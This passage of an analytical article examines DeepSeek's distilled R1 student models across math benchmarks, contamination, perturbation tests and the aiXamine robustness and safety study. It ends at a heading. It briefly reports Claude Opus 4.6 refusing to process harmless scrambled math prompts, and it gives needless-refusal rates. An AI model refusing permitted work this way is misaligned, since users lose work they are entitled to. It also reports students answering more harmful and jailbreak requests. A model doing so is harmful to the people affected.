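In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and six smaller models trained on R1's solutions. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, while the smaller models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same text from R1, so researchers can compare models of different sizes that learned from the same source.

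### How DeepSeek trained the students

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. According to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of the model from partway through this process wrote solutions to many problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions after removing those that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 200,000 more examples covered ordinary tasks such as writing and translation.

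DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models on these 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. This method is off-policy distillation with a filter for correct answers.

| Parameters | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
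| 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 70 billion | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 (671 billion) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Each score is the average share of correct answers over repeated attempts.

On MATH-500, the three largest students came within 3.4 points of R1, but they trailed it by 7 to 10 points on AIME and by 6 to 12 on GPQA's science questions. The smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored 16 points lower on GPQA. GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter student on GPQA, although DeepSeek wrote that this student beat GPT-4o "across the board".

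As a control, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6. Learning from the larger model's text was evidently much more effective than that amount of reinforcement learning.

The smaller students' lower scores may come more from inconsistency than from lack of skill. DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME question 64 times and took its most common answer. This way, the 7-billion-parameter student got 25 of the 30 questions right and the 70-billion-parameter student got 26, although their average scores were 14.5 points apart.

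### What a 30-question score can show

Scores on a 30-question contest depend a good deal on chance. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new contests as they appear, treat each answer as an independent trial. The standard error of a score is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of answers. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. For a model that scores 70% in one run through 30 questions, the standard error is 8.4 points and the interval runs from about 54 to 86. Balunovic and colleagues run each model four times, which makes N 120 and narrows the interval to between 62 and 78.

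The formula treats a second attempt at a question as if it were a new question. That is too optimistic if the aim is to estimate how well a model would do on other contests of the same kind. A model that always solves the same 21 questions will score 70% however often it runs. The variance in fact has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \overline{p_i(1-p_i)} + \text{Var}(p_i)$$

Here p_i is the model's chance of solving question i, and the bar means an average over questions. More runs reduce the error from the first part, but reducing the error from the second requires more questions.

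Results from Hochlehnert and colleagues give an idea of the sizes. In ten runs on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.3, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. For this model p(1−p) is 0.249. The first part is about 30 × 0.063² = 0.119, which leaves 0.130 for the second. The standard error of the ten-run average is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.119}{300} + \frac{0.130}{30}} \approx 0.069$$

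or 6.9 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

Less than one question separates the three largest students on AIME 2024, so their order is meaningless. R1's 10-point lead over the 70-billion-parameter student is more reliable. Both models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would affect both, and DeepSeek averaged 64 runs.

Chance also explains some reported improvements. Several groups trained the smallest student further with reinforcement learning, and one of them, Open-RS, reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the three Open-RS models ten times each on AIME 2024, the models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, compared with 28.7 for the original student. Of the methods the researchers tested on this student, only DeepScaleR gave clear gains across tests.

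### The 2025 and 2026 contests

The 2025 AIME took place in February, a month after DeepSeek released the students, so the test was new to all of them. The results in the table come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, except those for the largest student, which come from *CHIMERA* (2026), a study of synthetic reasoning data.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
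| R1 student, 1.5 billion | 28.7 | 22.3 | 6.4 | 22% |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 52.3 | 39.0 | 13.3 | 25% |
| R1 student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 55.3 | 14.7 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 58% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 19.2 | 69% |
| LIMR (7 billion) | 30.7 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 75% |

The three students' scores fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that the smaller ones depended more on familiar questions. Any one student's fall could be due to chance. Because the two contests have different questions, the 7-billion-parameter student's 13-point fall has a standard error of nearly 10 points. Every model's score fell, but this adds little evidence because they were all tested on the same two contests and the second may have been harder. R1 scored 75% on 15 of the 2025 questions, about 5 points below its 2024 score, but 15 questions are too few to show that the teacher's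 performance declined less than its students'.

Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to adjust for the difference in difficulty between the two years. If contestants at a given rank scored about the same in both years, a model should too. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and an early version of QwQ scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest, which suggests that AIME 2024 was contaminated. Contamination probably explains some of the student models' drop too, and it may have begun before distillation, since the undistilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B also lost more than half of its score. Even AIME 2025 isn't perfectly clean. Balunovic and colleagues found problems online similar to 8 of its 30 questions, though most of these were easy.

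The last three rows of the table help isolate the effect of distillation. The 7-billion-parameter student, Oat-Zero and LIMR all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Oat-Zero and LIMR learned by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Their scores fell by about 70% on the new contest, while the student's fell by 25%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning generalizes better than current reinforcement learning on small models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers limited the models built on Qwen's mathematics series to 4,096 tokens and allowed the others 32,768. Even so, the results do not support the idea that distillation made the student dependent on old questions.

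The 70-billion-parameter student scored 59.4 on AIME 2026, slightly higher than on AIME 2025, so its score did not keep falling as the contests got further from its training data.

The gap is larger on harder tests. In May 2025, DeepSeek updated R1 and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on the new version's reasoning. *CHIMERA* gives scores for both models and for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very difficult questions from many subjects.

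| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated R1 (671 billion) | 91.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 | 17.7 |
| Its student (8 billion) | 82.2 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 81.6 | 81.0 | 59.2 | 65.8 | 7.3 |

The student trailed its teacher by 9 points on AIME 2024 and by 20 on HMMT. Both contests took place before the update, so neither was a fresh test for either model. On AIME 2026, which was fresh, the student scored 78.0, about the same as on AIME 2025. The wide gap on HMMT therefore seems to reflect a difference in ability that is only partly visible on the easier AIME. Two OpenAI models show the same pattern in *MathArena*. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was within a point of gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 (89.2 against 90.0) but 15 points behind on HMMT (75.0 against 90.0).

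### When the familiar method no longer works

Even a new contest contains many familiar kinds of problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters old problems to test whether models keep using a known method when it no longer works. Twelve doctoral students took problems from the hardest level of MATH and wrote two new versions of each, with as few edits as possible. The "simple" version has a different answer but can be solved by the same method, much like the problems in GSM-Symbolic, an earlier test that replaces the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. The "hard" version needs a different method. There are 279 problems of each kind.

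In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random as presenters. The solver has to find the probability that those three are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and in 10 of these the three sit in a row, one for each possible person in the middle, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been a neighbour of both the first and the third. The trio must therefore still be consecutive, with the middle person presenting second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be in the middle, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices are successful. The answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

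Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, worked out that all three people must sit together, then gave the old answer of 1/12. In 20 trials it solved the problem half the time, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, none of them an R1 student. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Parameters | Original | Simple | Hard | Points lost, original to hard | Share lost |
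|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | not disclosed | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 | 41% |
| GPT-4-turbo | not disclosed | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 22.6 | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not disclosed | 41.9 | 41.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 54% |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 7 billion | 43.7 | 40.1 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 61% |
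| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 | 73% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 3.8 billion | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 45% |

Two small models scored about the same as a much larger one on the benchmark. NuminaMath was 2 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the original problems but 9 points behind on the hard versions, a difference well beyond chance. Huang and colleagues had drawn problems from both MATH's training set, which developers may use, and its test set. NuminaMath appeared to match Opus only because it did so well on the problems it could have trained on. It scored 51.2 to Opus's 39.0 on originals from the training set, but 33.0 to Opus's 46.1 on originals from the test set.

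Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is a better case. It scored about the same as GPT-4-turbo on test-set originals (58.3 against 59.1) and on their simple versions (53.9 against 53.0), but lower on their hard versions (23.5 against 31.3). With 115 problems, that last gap could be chance, and over all 279 it is only about 1.8 standard errors. These results suggest that a small specialist model can match a large general one on familiar problems and fall behind when the method has to change.

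The hard versions require harder mathematics, so even a model that had memorized nothing would score somewhat lower on them. Huang and colleagues found that weaker models more often failed because they miscalculated, missed cases or lacked knowledge. Misuse of a remembered method was more noticeable in strong models. In a manual check of 20 errors, the researchers attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to such misuse. The small models' larger losses are therefore weak evidence that they rely more on memorized methods.

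*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) examines individual problems instead of average scores. It takes problems that a model solves on every attempt and rewrites them with new names, a new setting, distracting details or typing errors. Another kind of rewrite adds a premise that contradicts the rest, so the correct response is that the problem has no solution. A model's success on a problem counts as robust if accuracy falls by at most 10 points on every kind of rewrite, and as spurious if it falls by at least 25 points on any one kind. The models tested include DeepSeek's later 8-billion-parameter student.

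This rule avoids confusing fragility with a low starting score, but it needs many attempts per problem. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any version of a problem and makes eight attempts at each version. For any one rewrite, the chance of two or more failures, a drop of at least 25 points from a perfect score, is 19%. With seven kinds of rewrite, the chance that at least one shows such a drop is about three in four, even though the model handles all the versions equally well.

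### Scrambled text and planted errors

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Its 13 transformations include reversing the order of words, interleaving two problems and writing the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt told the model how to undo the change, except in one case that needed no explanation. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some open models fell much further, including Qwen3-30B (47% on average) and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B (53%). The accuracy of DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model dropped to zero on transformations that break words into single characters.

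These results mostly measure how well the models decode altered text. Most tokens contain several letters, so text split into characters is far from anything a language model normally handles. All the models coped fairly well when only the wording changed. Golikov and colleagues also counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong, and decoding uses up part of that limit. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by an average of 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. The test did not include R1, so the distilled model's failures can't be compared with those of R1, its teacher.

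In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy fell in all five open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, so greater size did not prevent the decline.

Size appears to matter more when the reasoning contains a mistake. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical errors into partly written solutions and measured how often models still reached the right answer. Accuracy dropped by 58% for Ministral 3B, 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 3% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 7% for GPT-5.2. Recovering from mistakes is important for distilled models like DeepSeek's, whose long solutions give them many chances to make one. The tested models come from different developers, however, so their training may explain some of the difference.

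### Accuracy and agreement with the teacher

DeepSeek says its method transfers a large teacher model's reasoning patterns to a small student model. A high score is only indirect evidence of that, because the student can reach the right answer through different reasoning. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) measured accuracy and resemblance to the teacher separately in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*.

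Researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, common-sense questions and instructions, using three kinds of distillation. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the same tasks without a teacher. In mathematics, distillation's advantage over this control shrank as the Qwen models got larger, from 10.4% at 0.5 billion parameters to 7.5% at 1.5 billion, 5.4% at 3 billion and 0.2% at 7 billion. A teacher with better scores did not reliably produce a better student, but a teacher that had not been trained on the task could lower the student's performance by up to 40%.

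Ramesh and colleagues define agreement as the share of questions on which student and teacher give the same final answer. They measure fidelity, the similarity of the two models' written reasoning, with BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. In mathematics, they found no significant correlation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher, and some accurate students had low fidelity. The paradox in the paper's title is that distillation can make a student more accurate without making it reason like its teacher.

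A student model can become more accurate without agreeing more often with its teacher. In a hypothetical example, the teacher answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the student answers 60. If the student then learns to solve ten questions that the teacher gets wrong, its accuracy rises by 10 points but its agreement with the teacher does not rise.

Fidelity is harder to interpret because BLEU measures wording. Two solutions that follow the same steps in different words can score low, and a solution that copies the teacher's sentences but changes one number can score high and be wrong. Ramesh and colleagues also limited text to 256 tokens in training, whereas R1's students generate thousands. Their study is good evidence that a student can be accurate without copying its teacher faithfully, but it does not show how closely DeepSeek's students follow R1's reasoning.

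### VibeThinker outside mathematics

A model the size of DeepSeek's smallest R1 student can score much higher than that student did. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same model DeepSeek started from. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 80.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.9 for DeepSeek's student and 79.8 for R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters.

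VibeThinker-1.5B matched R1 only on some kinds of task. On GPQA, it scored 46.7 and R1 scored 71.5, a gap of about 25 points, which is far too large to be chance on a test of 198 questions. VibeThinker also scored 74.4 on AIME 2025 and 50.4 on the 2025 HMMT, but both contests took place months before its release, so the problems may not have been new to it.

A larger version, with 3 billion parameters, followed in June 2026. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that, with an added method called CLR, the model scored 96.7 on AIME 2025 and 97.1 on AIME 2026, though the 2026 contest also took place before the model's release. The model was 9 points ahead of the updated R1 on AIME 2025 but 8 points behind it on GPQA, where it scored 72.9. Its developers advise caution about the GPQA result. They limit their claim to reasoning tasks with checkable answers and do not claim that the model can replace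 leading general-purpose models.

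## DeepSeek's distilled models under altered wording and harmful requests

The mathematics tests show little about how DeepSeek's students respond to altered wording in ordinary prose or to harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues tested both in *aiXamine*. On altered wording, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 out of 100, while the student that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that model on R1's text scored 2.6. Deniz and colleagues blame the method of distillation, but their own figures suggest that the platform failed to find an answer in most of the student's replies. The evidence that the students refuse fewer harmful requests is stronger.

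### Nine scores for 121 models

aiXamine is a public website that sends prompts to a model and scores the replies. The August 2026 study reports more than 5,000 runs of 46 tests on 121 models. It combines the tests into nine scores out of 100, which cover altered wording, unfamiliar styles, jailbreaks, harmful requests, needless refusals, made-up facts, insecure code, privacy and bias. Higher is better on all nine. For needless refusals, the score is roughly the share of harmless prompts that the model answers.

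In nearly all the tests, a model received each prompt once and could write up to 2,048 tokens. The temperature was zero, so the model always picked the most probable next token. Fixed rules or other language models graded the replies.

| Model | Altered wording | Unfamiliar style | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 55.4 | 90.3 |
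| R1 student of Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 10.0 | 73.4 | 43.9 | 89.2 |
| R1 student of Qwen2.5-14B | 7.9 | 30.5 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 79.4 |
| R1 student of Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 59.4 | 80.5 |

The Llama student's average over all nine scores is 50.9, compared with 72.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The scores for altered wording and unfamiliar style account for 63% of that difference. The other seven scores fell by 1 to 23 points.

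The study also lists scores for R1, 67.2 for altered wording and 86.2 for unfamiliar style, but these probably belong to another model. On every task and style, they match the scores that Deniz and colleagues published in April 2025 for a model they called "Deepseek Chat". The August 2026 study reports results for the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025, after those scores first appeared. The table therefore cannot show whether the distilled models are less robust than R1.

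### One letter in a film review

Half of the score for altered wording comes from AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. It contains sentences from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, that were altered to mislead models. For example, a favourable film review says that the "primitive force of this film seems to bubble up". When an attack program changed "bubble" to "bybble", the attacked model changed its label from positive to negative, although a reader would still recognise the sentence as praise.

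Other attacks swap in near-synonyms, paraphrase the sentence or add irrelevant text such as a random web address. Wang and colleagues used 14 methods, some based on human-written examples. They ran the automatic attacks against BERT and two similar systems, and kept an altered sentence only if all three misclassified it. Many attacks also changed the sentence's meaning, so the researchers had five people label each result. At least four of the five agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The finished collection, AdvGLUE, was hard for models of the time. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, averaged 41.7 on it, compared with 93.2 on GLUE.

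aiXamine uses 576 examples from AdvGLUE and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++, a later collection. Researchers made AdvGLUE++ by attacking three of the imitation models of 2023, Alpaca, Vicuna and a variant of Vicuna. Both collections cover the same five tasks, and the prompt for each task asks for "exactly" one of two or three labels. The score is the average of ten accuracies, one for each task in each collection. Four of the tasks have two possible labels and one has three, so a model that guessed at random would score about 46.7.

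The score for unfamiliar style comes from a single task. The platform rewrites each of 872 sentences from film reviews in ten ways. The model then labels each result as positive or negative, and guessing would score 50.

### The entropy explanation

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to off-policy distillation. They say that a complete distillation adds an on-policy stage afterwards, but that "R1-style" students are trained without it because student and teacher use different lists of tokens.

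Deniz and colleagues expect off-policy training to make the student extremely confident. As its confidence rises, the entropy (spread) of its predictions falls towards zero. They argue that this sharpens the boundary between answers until a small change to the input can switch the student's answer. They add that without an on-policy stage, the student's predictions can also drift further from the teacher's.

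One step in this argument fails under the conditions of the test. A model turns a raw score z for each possible token into a probability by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where i is the token in question, j runs over all the tokens and T controls the spread. Lowering T concentrates the probability and reduces the entropy, but the token with the highest score still has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 and "negative" 0.45. Cutting T to a tenth of its value changes these to 0.88 and 0.12, and the more probable label is still "positive". Since aiXamine had each model choose the most probable token every time, a student with sharper predictions and the same ranking of tokens would have given exactly the same answers.

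Distillation could still have made the student fragile by changing which token ranks first. In a long solution, one altered word might change an early step and everything after it. But that would be a different fault from low entropy, and Deniz and colleagues did not report the entropy of any student's predictions. Small changes that pushed answers across a decision boundary at random would not explain a score of 2.6 either, because they would lower the score on a two-label task only to about 50%.

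The Qwen3-8B student is also hard to reconcile with Deniz and colleagues' explanation. DeepSeek distilled it off-policy, on reasoning text from the updated R1, yet it scored higher than the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on both altered wording and unfamiliar style. A later on-policy stage could have protected it, but Deniz and colleagues mention none and describe R1-style students in general as lacking one. If this student also lacked one, off-policy distillation alone cannot be enough to cause the collapse.

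### Answers that the platform may not have read

Deniz and colleagues do not discuss the possibility that most of the students' answers went unread, which is an inference from their tables and from other tests of the same students. The clearest figures are in the April 2025 version of the study, which breaks the results down by task. The table gives the AdvGLUE results.

| Task | Labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | R1 student of Qwen2.5-14B |
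|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 2 | 53.4 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| Does one sentence imply the other? (RTE) | 2 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 0.0 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 2 | 73.6 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Do these questions mean the same? | 2 | 76.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Does the premise imply the hypothesis? (MNLI) | 3 | 56.2 | 14.0 | 2.5 |

The percentages fit 148 film reviews and 81 RTE pairs, so the student got credit for none of the 229 two-choice questions. To choose the wrong label every time, it would have had to distinguish the labels perfectly and then reverse them. AdvGLUE can push a model below chance because its makers selected sentences that fool models, but usually not to zero; ELECTRA averaged 41.7. A score of zero is much easier to explain if the student wrote something other than the required label or never reached one.

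The student did respectably only on pairs of questions, and that result accounted for 86% of its total score for altered wording once AdvGLUE++ is included. It isn't obvious why distillation would preserve that skill and destroy the others. A difference in how the student phrased its answers could explain the pattern.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many answers had no readable label. If both students guessed at random whenever they gave a readable label, the Llama student would have to give one about 6% of the time to score 2.6 instead of 46.7. The Qwen2.5-14B student would have to give one 17% of the time to get its score.

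Some models that were not distilled from R1 show signs of the same problem. Qwen2.5-14B itself scored below chance on four of the five tasks, and lower overall than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Another distilled model, built on Llama-3.1-8B by the company Deep Cogito, scored 59.5 on the film reviews, above the 53.4 of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 9.9 on RTE. RTE accounts for more than half of the Deep Cogito model's fall in the altered-wording score, from 57.5 to 38.9.

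The scores for unfamiliar style contain another clue. If a test has 872 sentences in each style, a model's accuracy must be a whole number divided by 872, and all ten of GPT-4o's published scores fit that rule. The Qwen2.5-14B student's do not. Its score on sentences with typing errors was 38.58%, but 336 correct answers out of 872 would be 38.53% and 337 would be 38.65%. All ten of its scores do fit a total of 197 sentences. The same calculation for other models gives these totals:

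| Model | Sentences that fit the published scores | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 872 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 766 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 555 | 62.7 |
| R1 student of Qwen2.5-14B | 197 | 30.5 |
| R1 student of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91 | 14.1 |

The platform therefore seems to have left out most of the sentences before it scored the R1 students. The study doesn't explain the omission. The platform may have kept a sentence only when it could read the model's label for the unaltered version. In that case, the 14-billion-parameter student would have failed to give a readable label for 77% of the unaltered sentences, and the unfamiliar styles would not be the main cause of its low score.

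Other tests show that the students can do this kind of task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) had R1's students label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student was right 95.2% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student 97.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated, since the prompts included 10 or 20 labelled examples and the researchers reported whichever number worked best for each model. The reviews were also unaltered, so the result is not evidence of robustness. But a model with that skill should not fall to 10% on a two-label task merely because the style has changed.

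Even on aiXamine, the 14-billion-parameter student did about as well as Qwen2.5-14B on some tests with fixed answers. In the April 2025 version, it scored 58.3 on TruthfulQA, which has multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, compared with 56.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented information, the student scored 64.1 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 65.9. The platform evidently had no general problem processing the student's replies, so any fault in the platform probably lies in how it handled particular prompts or labels.

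### Token limits and a change of grader

The limit of 2,048 tokens is another possible cause of missing answers, but Huang and Wang's timings suggest that it was not the main one. When the student models rated product reviews on a five-point scale without examples, the 8-billion-parameter model took 2.56 seconds per review at 82 tokens a second, or about 210 tokens for the prompt and reply together. The 14-billion-parameter model used about 190. To reach the limit, film-review sentences would need about ten times as many tokens, which they should not.

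The token limit could still have cut off answers to the harder tasks. Huang and Wang also ran their models at a temperature of 1, which makes the text more varied, whereas a model at temperature zero sometimes repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. The researchers would have to check the length of the replies to rule out cut-off answers.

The date of each test may matter more. The 2026 table repeats the Qwen2.5-14B student's April 2025 scores for altered wording and unfamiliar style. Deniz and colleagues must have tested the Qwen3-8B student later, because DeepSeek had not released it by April 2025. In the April version, the platform searched each AdvGLUE reply for a label. According to the 2026 version, language models grade any test that has no specific judge, and such a grader might find an answer at the end of a long solution that the label search missed. The Qwen3-8B student's much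 higher scores could therefore be due more to better grading than to greater robustness. The Llama student does not appear in the April tables, so it is unclear which method produced its score.

Deniz and colleagues checked their grading by having a second language model grade the full set of tests. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985, which is good evidence that the choice of grader made little difference overall. The high correlation does not rule out missing answers, because neither grader could give credit for a label that the student never wrote.

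### What the hidden states measure

Deniz and colleagues also looked inside the models. They gave 50 altered film-review sentences to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and two distilled versions of each. One version was DeepSeek's R1 student. Deep Cogito made the other by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a model uses extra computation to produce better answers and then learns from them. At the end of each prompt, they recorded the model's last hidden state, a list of numbers from which it computes the probability of each possible next token.

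They compared each distilled model's list u with the original model's list v by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Original model | R1 student | IDA version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.094 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.069 | 0.532 |

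Deniz and colleagues take the R1 students' low values as support for the entropy explanation. The values show a large internal difference between the models, but not that this difference made the students fragile. A model uses the last hidden state in a prompt mainly to choose the first token of its reply. An R1 student normally begins with reasoning, while an ordinary assistant begins with the label it was asked for, so their hidden states should differ at that point even if both models understood the sentence equally well.

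Prompt format could add to the difference. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and DeepSeek's students use different markers from the original Llama and Qwen models. Deniz and colleagues do not say whether they gave each model its own format or used one format for all. In the first case, the prompts ended in different tokens. In the second, some models received prompts unlike those in their training.

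The similarity also doesn't track robustness in the IDA models. The IDA version of Llama-3.1-8B stayed closer to its original than the IDA version of Qwen2.5-14B did, but in the April 2025 results its score for altered wording fell 19 points, while the Qwen version's rose 10. The experiment also included no unaltered sentences. If the R1 students' hidden states differ just as much from the originals' on ordinary text, the similarity measure can't be used to judge the effect of the alterations.

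The choice of comparison model is also a problem. According to the April 2025 version, the tests focused on instruction-tuned models, so the "Llama-3.1-8B" in the tables is probably Meta's assistant, which had extensive post-training. However, DeepSeek lists "Llama-3.1-8B" and "Qwen2.5-14B" as the starting points for its students, without the "Instruct" that it adds for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Those names suggest that it started from models with little or no such training. The two rows would then compare two kinds of post-training applied to the same pretrained model, rather than one model before and after distillation. The student might never have learned to reply with "exactly" one word, rather than having lost that ability during distillation.

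### How to settle the question

The first check doesn't require running a model. Deniz and colleagues say that the replies to individual prompts are public on the aiXamine website, so someone could count how many of the R1 students' AdvGLUE replies contain a wrong label, how many contain a right label that the platform missed, and how many stop before reaching a label.

A rerun should then test all three students in the table and the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of their starting models. Each model needs its own prompt format and an output limit long enough to finish its reasoning. The same grader should score every model, looking for the label after the reasoning ends. The run should include both the original and altered GLUE sentences. *aiXamine* gives only the altered scores, but *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed models, measures the points lost between the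 two. If a student scored 95% on the originals and 3% on the altered sentences, the altered wording would have caused the drop. If it scored 4% and 3%, the problem would be how the student answers or how the platform reads its answers.

To test the entropy explanation, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on R1's text, give only one of them an on-policy stage afterwards, and measure the entropy and accuracy of both models' answers. The teacher in the on-policy stage would need to share the student's list of tokens, so R1 may not be suitable.

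### Harmful requests

Unread answers cannot easily explain the students' lower scores on harmful requests. The score there is the share of replies that a grader considers safe, and an empty or unfinished reply would usually count as safe, so missing answers would raise a student's score. On average, 26.6% of the Llama student's replies were unsafe, compared with 3.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The student scored 43.9 for resisting jailbreaks, below Llama-3.1-8B's already modest 55.4.

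The loss varies a good deal from test to test. In the April 2025 version, Deniz and colleagues used six tests of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-14B and its R1 student scored almost the same on one set of provocative questions (97.4 and 97.2), but on HarmfulQA, another set of harmful questions, they scored 96.8 and 80.8. The widest gap, 92.6 to 71.0, was on a test that gives a model the start of an offensive sentence and measures how toxic its continuation is.

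That last gap may exaggerate the danger, because a student that reasons about an offensive sentence is likely to quote it, and a toxic-language filter could penalise the quotation. In the 2026 results, Qwen3.5-27B scored at least 98.8 on seven tests of harmful requests, but 31.4 on this test and 42.2 on the other one that relies on an automatic content filter. The drop on HarmfulQA is better evidence of a change in which requests the student answers.

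A model could refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become more likely to answer all requests, including harmless ones. This fits the 7-billion-parameter student, which answered more harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B and also answered more harmless ones (89.9 against 83.3). The 14-billion-parameter student refused fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-14B but answered fewer harmless ones (79.4 against 89.5), so it had become worse at telling them apart.

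These results do not prove that learning from R1 erased an ability to refuse. If DeepSeek began with models that had little safety training, those models rarely refused harmful requests to begin with. Deniz and colleagues' comparison would then reflect the absence of safety training that Meta and Alibaba had included in their own assistants. The danger of deploying a student would be the same, but the remedy might be simpler, since the developer would need to add safety training rather than change the distillation method.

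### Smaller losses in Chinese, and their repair

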